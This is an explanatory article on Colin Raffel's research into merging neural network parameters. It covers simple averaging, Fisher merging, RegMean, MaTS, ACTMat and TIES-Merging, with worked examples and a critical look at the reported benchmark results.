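# Colin Raffel's research on model merging, from Fisher merging to TIES-Merging

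## What is model merging, and why does Raffel want communities to build models with it?

Model merging is a machine learning technique that combines several trained neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It requires little or no further training. The merged network is the same size as one of the originals and takes the same amount of computation to run. Ensembling, an older practice, instead runs every network and pools their predictions, so an ensemble of ten networks needs about ten times the memory and computation of one.

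Most merging begins with a base model, a network that an organisation has pre-trained, often at great expense, on a large and general body of data. A well-known example is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Other people then fine-tune the base model, which means they train it further, far more cheaply, on a narrower task such as judging whether a film review is positive. Models fine-tuned from the same base model have the same structure but slightly different parameter values. The models combined in a merge are called its constituent models. Simple averaging, the most basic method, sets each parameter of the merged model to the mean of that parameter's values in the constituent models.

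A toy network with three parameters is enough to show the arithmetic, although real models have hundreds of millions of parameters or more.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned to judge sentiment | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Fine-tuned to sort by topic | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Simple average of the two | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

Subtracting the base model's parameters from a fine-tuned model's gives a task vector, which is the change fine-tuning made to each parameter. Here, the sentiment model's task vector is (0.4, 0, 0.2) and the topic model's is (0, −0.4, −0.2). Averaging the models gives the same result as adding the mean of their task vectors to the base model. The merged model is θ₀ + (τ₁ + … + τₙ)/n, where θ₀ is the base model's parameters and τ₁ to τₙ are the task vectors.

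The table also shows that averaging can lose some of what each model learned. Parameters 1 and 2 each moved for only one task, and the merged model keeps half of each move. Parameter 3 moved in opposite directions for the two tasks, so averaging returns it to where it began. This loss is called interference. Colin Raffel, an associate professor at the University of Toronto, has worked since 2021 on methods that lose less than simple averaging. These include Fisher merging, which gives more weight to the parameters that matter most to each model's predictions, and TIES-Merging, which resolves conflicts in direction before averaging.

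Researchers usually compare a merged model with one produced by multitask training, in which one team gathers the data for all the tasks and trains a single model on it. A merged model that performs worse can still be useful, because simple averaging needs only the finished models and can therefore include those whose owners cannot share their data.

### Why the models must share a starting point

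Averaging the parameters of two good networks is not guaranteed to produce a good network. Training lowers a network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. If we picture all possible parameter settings as a landscape whose height is the loss, two trained networks are at two low points. Simple averaging picks the point halfway along the straight line between them, and the merged model fails if that point is on a ridge.

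Networks trained from separate random starts usually do have a ridge between them. One reason is that the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. Suppose two networks learn to detect the same two features, but the first puts them in slots A and B and the second in slots B and A. Both networks work well, but averaging them mixes the two features in each slot. Ainsworth and colleagues showed in *Git Re-Basin* (2022) that reordering one network's units to match the other's before averaging can sometimes fix this.

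Networks that share the early part of their training can settle in the same basin of the loss landscape. In 2019, Frankle and colleagues trained a network for a while, copied it, and went on training the copies separately with different random noise. When the shared training was long enough, the copies ended up in the same basin, with low loss all along the straight line between them. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity, and Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone build their explanation of parameter averaging around it in *Model Merging*, a tutorial from December 2025. Wolfe notes in a survey, also titled *Model Merging*, that networks reach this stability very early in training, so the shared part can be brief.

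Models fine-tuned from one base model are good candidates for averaging because they share a long period of pre-training. In *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Fine-tuned Language Models*, which Raffel co-wrote, Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023) found that such models lie in a common region of weight space. They used the centre of that region as a new starting point for fine-tuning. It worked at least as well as the original base model on 11 of 12 datasets, with an average accuracy gain of 3.06 points. Low-loss paths are only part of the explanation, as Don-Yehiya, Venezian and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *ColD Fusion*. Even models fine-tuned on the same task sometimes end up with weights that no straight low-loss path connects, and differences between tasks add a further complication.

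People who want to merge their models must all start from the same base model, and when a better one appears, they can't simply apply their old task vectors to it. Raffel and colleagues list transferring task vectors between models among the field's open problems.

### Models built like open-source software

Raffel published *A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software* on his blog in December 2021 and repeated the proposal in a 2023 Viewpoint for the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*. He complains that pre-trained models are typically never updated. Users had downloaded BERT tens of millions of times, yet a model like it typically keeps the faults and biases it was released with until a better model replaces it. Pre-training is also expensive (estimates for OpenAI's GPT-3 ran to millions of dollars). As a result,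 many of the most popular models come from small, rich teams, and most researchers have no say in their design.

Raffel contrasts model development with that of Python, the open-source programming language. If its developers had frozen Python after the first release, it would have no Boolean variables, sets or Unicode, and it would lack thousands of bug fixes that volunteers have contributed over decades. He wants a large community to improve models in the same piecemeal way. His motive is partly political. In *Updates, January 2026*, Raffel (2026) traced his lab's work on collaborative development to a worry about the concentration of power as models grew better and more expensive. He also expects better results, and told Analytics India Magazine that open development by a huge community is "a more effective and equitable mode of development".

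Software communities rely on tools that model builders lack, including a way to send small changes. A programmer can submit a patch of a few lines, but someone who has trained a model even briefly must send every parameter, because gradient descent, the standard training procedure, typically alters all of them at every step. Raffel points to research on ways to send less. A contributor can train a small added sub-network, called an adapter, and leave the rest of the model fixed, or send only some of the changes, or send them at lower numerical precision. In architectures made up of submodels that activate for different inputs, a contributor could replace one submodel without changing the rest.

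Merging is needed when two people change the same model at once. Programmers call the result a merge conflict, and version control software helps them resolve it. For models, Raffel considers averaging a strong baseline but warns that it can do damage when the contributors trained on different kinds of data. This is a serious limitation because a community's contributors would have different data. He again suggests modular architecture as an alternative, since updates to separate submodels do not conflict, but he leaves the question of when people can merge updates without loss to further research.

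Raffel has least to offer on how a maintainer should decide whether to accept a contribution. Open-source projects run automated tests on each proposed change. The natural test of a base model is to fine-tune it on other tasks and measure how well it does, but researchers typically use dozens of tasks, each with many training steps, and a project would have to repeat all of this for every contribution. To reduce the work, Raffel suggests that maintainers could reuse the updates from an earlier round of fine-tuning or keep the adapters they made for the previous version. They could also build a multitask model and test it directly on all its tasks, although such models often perform worse than models trained for one task.

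Even with cheaper tests, a community would still have to decide which tests to run. Raffel quotes Christian Kästner, who writes on software engineering for machine learning, to make the point that people can judge only whether a model is acceptable, not whether it is correct. If a change improves a model's summaries but slightly worsens its arithmetic, whether to accept it depends on what the model is for, and someone has to decide that. Raffel proposes that projects write down a model's intended uses and limits so that contributors know which changes are welcome. He does not say how a community would agree on those uses and limits.

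The rest of the scheme depends on that missing piece. Raffel would number versions of a model the way programmers number versions of software. A patch release would change some of the parameters and guarantee no significant loss on the tasks the model supports, though the guarantee would be only as reliable as the tests behind it. A minor release might alter the architecture but keep most of the parameters. A major release could replace the model outright while serving the same uses. Developers could then assemble systems from parts, such as a core language model with an added module for a new language or for looking things up in Wikipedia, and declare which versions of each part work together.

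Merging also falls short of the proposal because the constituent models need a shared starting point. A community that merges fine-tuned models can improve the base model, but it still depends on whoever paid to create it.

### Git-Theta

Raffel's group built some of the missing tooling. *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023) extends Git, the version control system that most programmers use. Git keeps a project's history as a series of snapshots and lets contributors work on separate branches that they later merge. Git LFS, the usual add-on for large files, stores a saved model as a single unit, so changing one parameter means storing a complete new copy. Git-Theta divides the model into parameter groups, such as one matrix of weights, and stores only the groups that have changed. If the contributor used a compact training method, it stores the compact form of the change. To merge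 two branches, it loads both versions and their last common ancestor, skips the groups that are identical in both branches, and for the others lets the user keep either branch's values, return to the ancestor's, or average the two branches.

Kandpal and colleagues tried this on T0 3B, a language model with about three billion parameters. They first trained it on one small dataset with LoRA, a method that writes the change to a large matrix as the product of two thin ones. They then fine-tuned one branch on the RTE dataset and the other on ANLI, averaged the branches, and deleted some vocabulary entries the model no longer needed. Git-Theta used 0.27 gigabytes to store the LoRA step, compared with 11.4 for Git LFS. It saved little when training had changed every parameter, and those commits took 10.4 to 10.6 gigabytes each. For the whole history they report 41.5 gigabytes against 57.0, but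 six Git LFS commits of 11.4 gigabytes come to 68.4, so the saving may be larger than they state. Git-Theta was slower, taking almost 16 minutes to add the merged model, compared with less than two and a half for Git LFS.

The merge raised the model's score on RTE. But RTE and ANLI both measure whether a model can tell if one piece of text follows from another, and one team trained both branches, so the example demonstrates the software more than it tests whether merging can combine different skills. Few outsiders seem to have adopted the tool. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / r-three / git-theta issue stats*, from mid-2025, show no new issues and one proposed code change in the preceding year. Over the project's life, three people had opened issues and seven had proposed code, both fewer than the nine who wrote the paper. Raffel and colleagues still listed Git-Theta among merging toolkits in December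 2025, but development looks dormant.

### ColD Fusion

Git-Theta gave contributors a place to store their changes to a model. Before that, in December 2022, Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a team mostly at IBM Research that included Raffel, had studied whether a model would keep improving if people repeatedly merged their changes into it. In their method, ColD Fusion (short for Collaborative Descent), each contributor downloads the current base model, fine-tunes it on a private dataset and sends the resulting parameters to a central repository. The repository does no training itself. It publishes the simple average of these parameters as the next base model, and the process repeats.

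The team simulated this with RoBERTa-base, a successor to BERT, and 35 English-language datasets. In each of 30 rounds, they drew eight datasets to represent eight contributors, and they ran the whole experiment five times. They scored the resulting model by fine-tuning it once more on each dataset. Its average score was up to 2.33 points higher than the original RoBERTa's, though Don-Yehiya and colleagues put the gain at 2.19 in their 2023 conference abstract. Ordinary multitask training gained 1.62 points and a single round of averaging only 0.92, so most of the benefit came from repetition. This is probably because contributors in a later round can repair damage done by the previous round's averaging.

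The model had already been trained on these datasets during the rounds, so new datasets are a more telling test. When 24 datasets were used in the rounds and 12 were held out, the fused model was as good a starting point for the unseen datasets as for the seen ones, though performance on the unseen datasets levelled off around the tenth round and then fell slightly. With only 100 training examples from each unseen dataset, the gain over RoBERTa reached 6.73 points after 20 rounds.

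These results are good for such a crude merging method, but they took 240 fine-tuning runs, with eight contributors in each of thirty rounds. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme can take more computation than multitask training on the same data. The contributors were also simulated. One team picked the datasets and used the same training recipe throughout, and nobody submitted a broken or malicious model. A real repository would need to catch such models, which is the testing problem Raffel raised. The paper only sketches how to do this, by testing the fused model regularly or flagging suspiciously large updates, so the problem is still open.

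The team released the fused model and its intermediate versions for download, but described their work as a method and "not a platform", and left others to run a public repository. Raffel has grown more cautious. In January 2026 he was still wondering how to coordinate open model development better, but thought that deeper collaboration "would likely be tricky", and recalled the pitfalls of BLOOM, a large language model built by hundreds of volunteers. A month later, in *Updates, February 2026*, Raffel (2026) reported that his lab had spent a year trying to improve a general model by merging in LoRA updates that strangers had uploaded, and had mostly concluded that this approach could not compete with the standard way of developing such a model.

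## How does Fisher merging decide which model's parameters count most?

ColD Fusion combined its contributors' models by simple averaging, which gives each model the same weight at every parameter, even when a parameter matters a lot to one model and hardly at all to another. In *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, Matena and Raffel (2021) proposed weighting each model's value for a parameter by the parameter's Fisher information, which measures how much that model's output probabilities change when the parameter changes slightly. Each model then has the most influence on the parameters that its predictions depend on.

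### Deriving the weighted average

The derivation starts from Bayesian statistics, which treats the right value of each parameter as uncertain. A model's posterior is a probability distribution over possible parameter values, given its training data. Matena and Raffel look for the parameters that are jointly most probable under the posteriors of all the models being merged.

Ordinary training produces a single value for each parameter and no posterior, so the shape of the distribution has to come from an assumption. The simplest choice is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with its peak at the trained value. For one parameter θ, the log probability under model i is then −½Fᵢ(θ − θᵢ)² plus a constant. Here θᵢ is the trained value and Fᵢ is the precision, which is high for a narrow bell and low for a wide one. Adding these terms for all M models and setting the derivative to zero gives the most probable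 value:

θ* = (F₁θ₁ + F₂θ₂ + … + F_Mθ_M) / (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_M)

If the Gaussians are equally wide in every direction and for every model, the precisions cancel and θ* is the plain mean. Matena and Raffel call simple averaging "isotropic merging" because it amounts to making this assumption.

They get more realistic widths from the Laplace approximation. It assumes that training has reached a peak of the posterior, and it fits a Gaussian with the same curvature as that peak. The curvature there equals the Fisher information matrix, which has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 100 million parameters the matrix would have 10 quadrillion entries, so Matena and Raffel keep only its diagonal, which is one number per parameter. They estimate that number from N of the model's training examples:

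F = (1/N) Σₙ E[(∂ log p(y|xₙ)/∂θ)²]

For each example xₙ, the term in brackets is the slope of the log probability of an output y as θ changes. The expectation E averages the squared slope over possible outputs, weighted by each output's probability under the model. A steep slope in either direction means that changing the parameter would change the prediction.

Suppose a parameter is 0.8 in one model, with a Fisher value of 9, and 0.2 in another, with a Fisher value of 1. The simple average is 0.5. The Fisher merge is (9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2)/10 = 0.74, much closer to the value from the model that is more sensitive to this parameter. For small changes, the penalty ½F(θ − θᵢ)² approximates how far a model's output probabilities shift when the parameter moves from its original value θᵢ to θ. Summed over both models, the penalty is 0.45 at the simple average and about 0.16 at the Fisher merge.

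Fisher information measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to a parameter at its final value, whether or not fine-tuning changed that parameter. If one task changed a parameter and the other didn't, but both models are equally sensitive to it, Fisher merging halves the change, just as simple averaging does. Fisher merging reduces interference only where the models' sensitivities differ.

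A user can favour one model by multiplying all of its Fisher values by a weight, λ. When a parameter's Fisher values are close to zero in every model, the formula divides by a tiny number, so Matena and Raffel keep the parameter's value from one chosen model. They found that the choice of model made little difference. They also leave each task's final classification layer unmerged, because different tasks have different sets of answers.

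### Tests of Fisher merging

In the first test, Matena and Raffel downloaded five fine-tuned copies of BERT for each of three language datasets from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Fisher merging beat simple averaging on all three datasets and scored about as well as an ensemble of the five models, while needing a fifth of the computation to run. However, all five models in each merge had learned the same task, so the test provides little evidence about combining different skills.

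The second test was on image recognition. Fine-tuning an image model on new data tends to lower its accuracy on the old data. An earlier method, WiSE-FT, limits this loss by averaging the model's parameters from before and after fine-tuning. Matena and Raffel replaced the simple average with a Fisher-weighted one and tried a range of overall weights. At the weight that gave the best average accuracy on five sets of unfamiliar images, Fisher merging was about 1% more accurate than WiSE-FT on ImageNet, the original dataset.

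They then tried to improve a model on one task by merging in a model trained on another. The target task was RTE, which has only 2,490 training examples, and the most useful donor was MNLI, which has 392,702 examples of the same kind of problem. A BERT model trained on RTE alone scored 63.7%. Merging in the MNLI model raised this to 72.2% with simple averaging and 73.2% with Fisher merging, but ordinary training on MNLI and then RTE reached 77.4%. Simple averaging therefore produced most of the gain from merging, and the extra point from Fisher weighting is small compared with the standard deviation of four to five points between runs. With six other donor tasks, the two merging methods scored within a point of each other.

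Matena and Raffel stress that merging helped with every donor, while ordinary training on some donors made the RTE score worse. This comparison favors merging, because they tried 50 values of λ and kept the one that scored best on up to 2,048 validation examples. RTE has only 277 validation examples, so they chose λ on the same examples they used to report the result. Merging could hardly lower the score under this search, since some values of λ give the donor almost no weight.

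Merging looked more useful as an addition to ordinary training. Merging any of the donors into a BERT model that had already trained on MNLI and then RTE raised its score further. With RoBERTa-large, a stronger model, the largest gain was 2.2 points, from merging in another RTE model. Adding a stage of ordinary training on a donor task significantly lowered the score, probably because it overwrote some of what the model had learned from MNLI.

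The last experiment tested domain adaptation. The usual method is to continue pre-training a general model on text from a field, such as biomedicine, and then fine-tune it. Matena and Raffel instead merged the field-specific model with one that had only been fine-tuned. The scores are F1, a measure of classification accuracy out of 100, averaged over five trials.

| | ChemProt (biomedicine) | ACL-ARC (computer science) | SciERC (computer science) |
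|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 82.7 | 70.5 | 81.0 |
| Simple averaging | 82.8 | 72.5 | 81.7 |
| Fisher merging | 83.1 | 73.2 | 81.3 |
| Further pre-training, then fine-tuning | 82.5 | 71.5 | 81.6 |

Fisher merging scored highest on two tasks, and simple averaging scored slightly higher than Fisher merging on SciERC. The two methods differed by less than a point on every task, and the standard deviation between trials on ACL-ARC was about two points.

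Matena and Raffel calculated that Fisher merging an RTE model took about a sixth of the computation needed to fine-tune one, while simple averaging took about 1/275. These figures count one test of the merged model. Testing all 50 values of λ would raise Fisher merging's figure to about a third. Apart from testing, nearly all of the computation goes into estimating the Fisher values, which a contributor could do once and share. The estimate also needs little data. With 256 examples from each task, the merged model scored 72.7% on RTE, compared with 73.4% using both full training sets.

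### Why few people use it

Fisher merging uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which treats parameters as if they acted independently. Suppose a model's output depends only on the sum of two parameters. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount would not change the output, and could bring both closer to the other model's values. But both parameters have high Fisher values, so Fisher merging keeps each near its trained value instead.

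A more practical obstacle is that computing the Fisher values requires data, and people who release models often do not release their training data. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) suspect that this has held the method back. They note that mergekit, a widely used merging library, leaves out Fisher merging because it does not support methods that need gradients or outside data.

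Li and colleagues avoid the extra computation of Fisher values by reusing averages that training has already produced. Adam, the most common training algorithm, keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient to set the size of its steps. This average is close to the Fisher diagonal but not identical, because Adam averages the gradients in a batch before squaring them and includes gradients from earlier in training. Li and colleagues tested the substitute in six settings, including merging, and found that it performed about as well as the ordinary Fisher values. Contributors would still have to save Adam's averages and upload them with the model.

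### RegMean

A year after Fisher merging, Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), at the University of Southern California and Bloomberg, introduced RegMean (short for regression mean) in *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models*. They tried to make each layer of the merged model produce the same outputs as the corresponding layers of the constituent models, instead of estimating which parameters matter.

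Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply their inputs by a matrix of weights W. Let Xᵢ hold the inputs that reach a layer when model i processes its own task's data. RegMean looks for the W that makes XᵢW as close as possible to XᵢWᵢ for all the models together, in the sense of least squares. This is an ordinary linear regression, with the solution

W* = (Σ XᵢᵀXᵢ)⁻¹ (Σ XᵢᵀXᵢWᵢ)

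The matrix XᵢᵀXᵢ describes which inputs the task uses and how they vary together. If a layer had two inputs, and the sentiment task activated only the first and the topic task only the second, RegMean would take the first input's weights from the sentiment model and the second's from the topic model, with no loss on either task. If both tasks used the inputs the same way, the formula would reduce to simple averaging.

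The exact formula sometimes produced broken models, so Jin and colleagues shrink the off-diagonal entries of each matrix, usually by a tenth. They average any parameters outside the linear layers.

Jin and colleagues merged five RoBERTa-base models, each trained to classify emotions in a different kind of text. Simple averaging scored 21.3, Fisher merging 28.3 and RegMean 38.7, while multitask training scored 47.8. When the task was finding names in text from six domains, Fisher merging scored 76.8, below both simple averaging at 81.6 and RegMean at 85.7. Jin and colleagues suggest that Fisher merging can produce a model very similar to just one of the models being merged. This is possible because a model with larger Fisher values throughout would dominate the average.

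RegMean has the same practical problem as Fisher merging, despite the word "dataless" in its paper's title. Whoever merges the models needs no data, but someone with data must first compute the matrices, and most models online come without them. Jin and colleagues also warn that the matrices might reveal something about private training data.

### MaTS

Tam, Bansal and Raffel (2023), in *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces*, showed that simple averaging, Fisher merging and RegMean are versions of one formula:

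θ* = (C₁ + … + C_M)⁻¹ (C₁θ₁ + … + C_Mθ_M)

Here θᵢ is the list of model i's parameters and Cᵢ is a matrix that represents what is important in that model. The result is simple averaging if Cᵢ is the identity matrix, Fisher merging if it is the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, and RegMean if it consists of repeated blocks of XᵢᵀXᵢ, scaled by the number of examples. Unlike the diagonal Fisher matrix, a matrix with off-diagonal entries can give weight to combinations of parameters.

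RegMean is a form of Fisher merging. The gradient of a linear layer's weights is the product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. If we assume that the outputs are independent and the gradient at the output is constant, the Fisher matrix depends only on the inputs and reduces to RegMean's blocks.

Better choices of Cᵢ can be too large to use in the formula. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, the Fisher matrix has about a trillion entries. K-FAC, an existing approximation, builds it from two much smaller matrices, one for the inputs and one for the gradients at the outputs, but the sum over several models is still impractical to invert. Tam and colleagues therefore rewrite the formula as a system of linear equations, (ΣCᵢ)θ* = ΣCᵢθᵢ, and solve it by the conjugate gradient method, which improves a guess step by step, choosing each new direction so that it does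 not undo earlier progress. The method only needs to multiply the matrix by vectors, so the computer never has to build or invert the matrix. They call this framework MaTS.

They tested it on T5-Large, a language model, and on image models. The table gives average accuracy across the tasks in each merge.

| | Eight language tasks | Seven language tasks | Eight image tasks (larger model) |
|---|---|---|---|
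| Simple averaging | 56.4 | 60.5 | 79.5 |
| Fisher merging | 57.7 | 64.0 | 82.5 |
| RegMean | 69.1 | 78.9 | 89.6 |
| MaTS | 72.5 | 81.5 | 90.2 |
| Multitask training | 80.5 | 84.5 | 93.5 |

The largest gain is from Fisher merging to RegMean. MaTS adds a few points on language tasks and little on image tasks, and multitask training scores highest throughout. Tam and colleagues also repeated the RTE experiment with MNLI as the donor, using fully fine-tuned BERT models. MaTS scored 79.4%, simple averaging 78.3% and Fisher merging 76.2%, while ordinary training on one task and then the other reached 86.6%. Fisher merging therefore scored below simple averaging here, although it had a small lead in the original paper.

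The results in the table do not come from the more detailed Fisher matrix. For fully fine-tuned models, Tam and colleagues got better results by starting from a weighted sum of task vectors and then solving RegMean's equations. Adding a second round with the K-FAC matrix raised the score on the eight language tasks from 72.5 to 73.5. But running the K-FAC version for up to 5,000 steps instead of 100 could significantly reduce accuracy, which they attributed to numerical instability.

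The Fisher matrix did better on small updates of the kind Raffel wants contributors to send. (IA)³ trains a few short vectors and leaves the rest of the model fixed, so the matrix's blocks are small enough to compute without K-FAC. RegMean cannot merge these vectors. With these blocks, MaTS scored 65.1 on the eight language tasks, compared with 55.9 for diagonal Fisher merging and 48.1 for simple averaging.

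For full models, MaTS needed about six times as much computation as RegMean but roughly 1,800 times less than multitask training. Tam and colleagues report a merge time on one GPU of 11 minutes in the main text and 21 minutes in an appendix. Either time is practical, but MaTS still needs data from every task.

### ACTMat

In *Updates, April 2026*, Raffel (2026) called RegMean a "cult classic" that works remarkably well but has few users. He said people rarely use it because it needs data and is easy to implement incorrectly, and he presented his group's new method, ACTMat, as a "data-free alternative to RegMean".

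In *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation*, Hameed, Tam and colleagues (2026) explain that the usual code for recording a layer's inputs misses some of the attention layers in a common family of image models. Fixing this raised RegMean's accuracy by 2.8 to 4.5 points. They suspect that such implementation differences explain why many earlier papers reported poor results for RegMean.

ACTMat replaces RegMean's input matrix with an estimate that requires only the parameters of the fine-tuned and base models. Let Δ be the change that fine-tuning made to a layer's weights, which is that layer's part of the task vector. Each training step changes the weights by a multiple of g zᵀ, where z is the layer's input and g is the gradient at its output. Δ is the sum of these changes, so it contains information about the inputs. ACTMat substitutes ΔᵀΔ for the input matrix in RegMean's formula.

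This works if three approximations hold. Multiplying out ΔᵀΔ pairs each example and training step with every other, and the terms for mismatched pairs must mostly cancel. The size of the gradient must be roughly unrelated to the input, or some inputs will count too heavily. The layer's inputs must also change little during fine-tuning. Hameed and colleagues proved that the three errors together limit how far the estimate's direction can differ from the true matrix's. They measured all three on an image model with eight tasks and found them relatively small. The proof assumes plain gradient descent on the full dataset at a fixed learning rate, but their models were trained on small batches with a variant of Adam.

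Even when all three approximations hold, ΔᵀΔ gives the true matrix only up to an unknown scale. The scale cancels in the formula if it is the same for every model, and Hameed and colleagues found that it was nearly the same in many layers. But the models in each of their test merges had been trained in very similar ways. If one model's training moved the weights twice as far in the same directions, its matrix would be four times as large, even if its task used the inputs no more heavily. Hameed and colleagues acknowledge that the scale could hurt performance in other settings. ACE-Merging, a similar method developed at the same time by another team, is meant for models trained under different conditions, but it has three extra settings that may need tuning.

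On seven language tasks with T5-Large, ACTMat scored 79.8%, close to RegMean's 80.8% and multitask training's 82.7%, while simple averaging scored 50.9%. Hameed and colleagues report that ACTMat beat the next-best data-free method by 5.1 points, but their full results include WUDI, which they mark as data-free and which scored 77.3%, reducing the lead to 2.5 points. On eight image tasks, ACTMat matched or slightly beat the best data-free methods with two models and trailed two of those methods by up to a point with a third model. ACTMat took 2.3 minutes to merge the T5-Large models, about half as long as RegMean.

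The hardest test used three public versions of OLMo-3-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and instruction-following. ACTMat averaged 54.2%, about the same as using the right specialist for each test (54.1%). RegMean and simple averaging both scored 49.4%. The best result, 55.1%, came from TSV, a data-free method that separates the main directions of each model's changes before combining them. For each test, Hameed and colleagues gave the merged model the matching specialist's prompt format, so users would need to know the type of task to expect the same scores.

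## How does TIES-Merging settle conflicts between models?

TIES-Merging, which Raffel and four colleagues introduced in 2023, builds on a simpler method called Task Arithmetic. It finds where the models' changes from fine-tuning conflict and resolves each conflict before averaging. It can do this from the task vectors alone, whereas Fisher merging and RegMean use data to estimate which parameters or inputs matter to each model.

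### Task Arithmetic

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, merged models by adding up their task vectors, scaling the sum and adding it to the base model:

θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τₙ)

The user chooses λ by testing several values on validation examples, which are held back from training. Setting λ to 1/n gives simple averaging, and setting it to 1 keeps every change at full size. In the toy example of a sentiment model and a topic model, simple averaging halved the changes that only one model had made. Task Arithmetic with λ = 1 keeps them at full size, but equal changes in opposite directions still cancel.

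Ilharco and colleagues tested the method on versions of CLIP, an image model, fine-tuned for eight classification tasks. Merging two models kept 98.9% of the separate models' accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

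Task Arithmetic's weakness is that it uses one λ for every parameter. If eight models each raise a parameter by 0.1, adding their changes at full size raises it by 0.8, far more than any of them needed. A smaller λ corrects this but also shrinks the changes that only one model made. In later tests on a language model, the best λ fell from about 1 for two tasks to 0.5 for seven.

### Two kinds of interference

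In *TIES-MERGING* (2023), Yadav, Tam and colleagues traced the losses from merging to two causes. One is redundant changes, because fine-tuning alters a great many parameters but most of the changes have little effect. When they kept only the largest 20% of the changes in each of eleven task vectors and reset the rest, the models scored about as well as before. In a merge, however, the small changes still count towards the mean. If one model needs a large change to a parameter and ten others barely moved it, averaging shrinks that change to roughly an eleventh of its size.

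The other cause is opposite signs, where one model raised a parameter and another lowered it. Yadav and colleagues found such conflicts even between two models, and even after discarding the smallest 80% of the changes, and the conflicts became more common as they added models. They were about as frequent among ten BERT models trained on the same task as among models trained on different tasks. Yadav and colleagues suspect that a large network can reach the same performance in many ways, so separate training runs push the same parameter in different directions. A sign conflict is therefore weak evidence that two tasks require incompatible changes to a parameter.

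### Trim, elect and merge

In their conference poster *Resolving Interference When Merging Models*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues compare merging to a vote in which models may disagree or abstain. TIES ("TrIm, Elect Sign & Merge") follows that idea.

The **trim** step keeps the k% of values in each task vector τₜ that are largest in magnitude and sets the others to zero. The result is τ̂ₜ.

**Elect.** For each parameter p, add up the trimmed values and take the sign of the total. This picks the direction with the greater total movement:

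γᵖ = sgn(τ̂₁ᵖ + … + τ̂ₙᵖ)

**Merge.** Average only the trimmed values whose sign matches the elected one. If Aᵖ is the set of models that have such a value, then

τᵖ = (1/|Aᵖ|) Σ τ̂ₜᵖ, summed over the models t in Aᵖ

The merged model is θ₀ + λτ, where λ again sets the overall size of the change. Here is the calculation for three models with four parameters each, keeping the top two values in each task vector and setting λ to 1.

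| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 | Parameter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Model B | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Model C | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| A after trimming | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B after trimming | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| C after trimming | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Elected sign | + | + | + | + |
| TIES result | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Plain mean | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

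For parameter 1, the positive values total 1.2 and the only negative value is -0.5, so the elected sign is positive and TIES averages 0.9 and 0.3. Each of the other parameters has a value left from only one model, and TIES keeps that value at full size.

Task Arithmetic with λ = 1 would give (0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.9), which is close to the TIES result. The methods differ more when models agree. If all three had raised a parameter by 0.5, Task Arithmetic would raise it by 1.5 and TIES by 0.5, because TIES divides the sum by the number of models that contributed.

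The election leaves the merged parameter further from the losing model's value than the plain mean would. Model B lowered parameter 1 by 0.5, but the merged model raises it by 0.6. The result also depends on the size of each model's changes. If model B's training had made all its changes three times as large, the merged model would have lowered parameter 1, even though two of the three models raised it.

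### Tests of TIES-Merging

Yadav and colleagues ran three main sets of tests. They trained (IA)³ vectors for eleven language tasks on T0-3B, the model from the Git-Theta test, and fully fine-tuned two sizes of the T5 language model on seven tasks. For images, they used two sizes of CLIP and the eight tasks from the Task Arithmetic paper. They first compared the methods with settings chosen on validation data, then compared Task Arithmetic and TIES on the fully fine-tuned models with fixed settings (k = 20 and λ = 1 for TIES, λ = 0.4 for Task Arithmetic). The table gives average scores.

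| | Smaller CLIP, eight tasks | Larger CLIP, eight tasks | T5-base, seven tasks | T5-large, seven tasks | T0-3B, eleven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 65.8 | 79.6 | 65.9 | 59.6 | 58.0 |
| Fisher merging | 68.3 | 82.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| RegMean | 71.8 | 83.7 | 71.2 | 73.2 | 58.0 |
| Task Arithmetic, tuned | 70.1 | 84.5 | 73.2 | 73.3 | 63.9 |
| TIES, tuned | 73.6 | 86.0 | 73.9 | 76.9 | 66.4 |
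| Task Arithmetic, fixed settings | 60.4 | 83.3 | 73.2 | 73.5 | – |
| TIES, fixed settings | 72.4 | 86.0 | 69.7 | 74.4 | – |
| Multitask training | 88.9 | 93.5 | 83.6 | 88.1 | 73.1 |

With validation data, TIES had the highest score of any merging method in every column, though multitask training scored well above it. TIES's lead over RegMean is doubtful. On T0-3B, RegMean's scores equal those of simple averaging on every dataset, probably because RegMean cannot merge (IA)³ vectors. With the larger image model, RegMean scored 89.6 in the later MaTS tests, above the 86.0 that TIES scored here. The two sets of tests seem comparable, because simple averaging and multitask training scored almost exactly the same in both.

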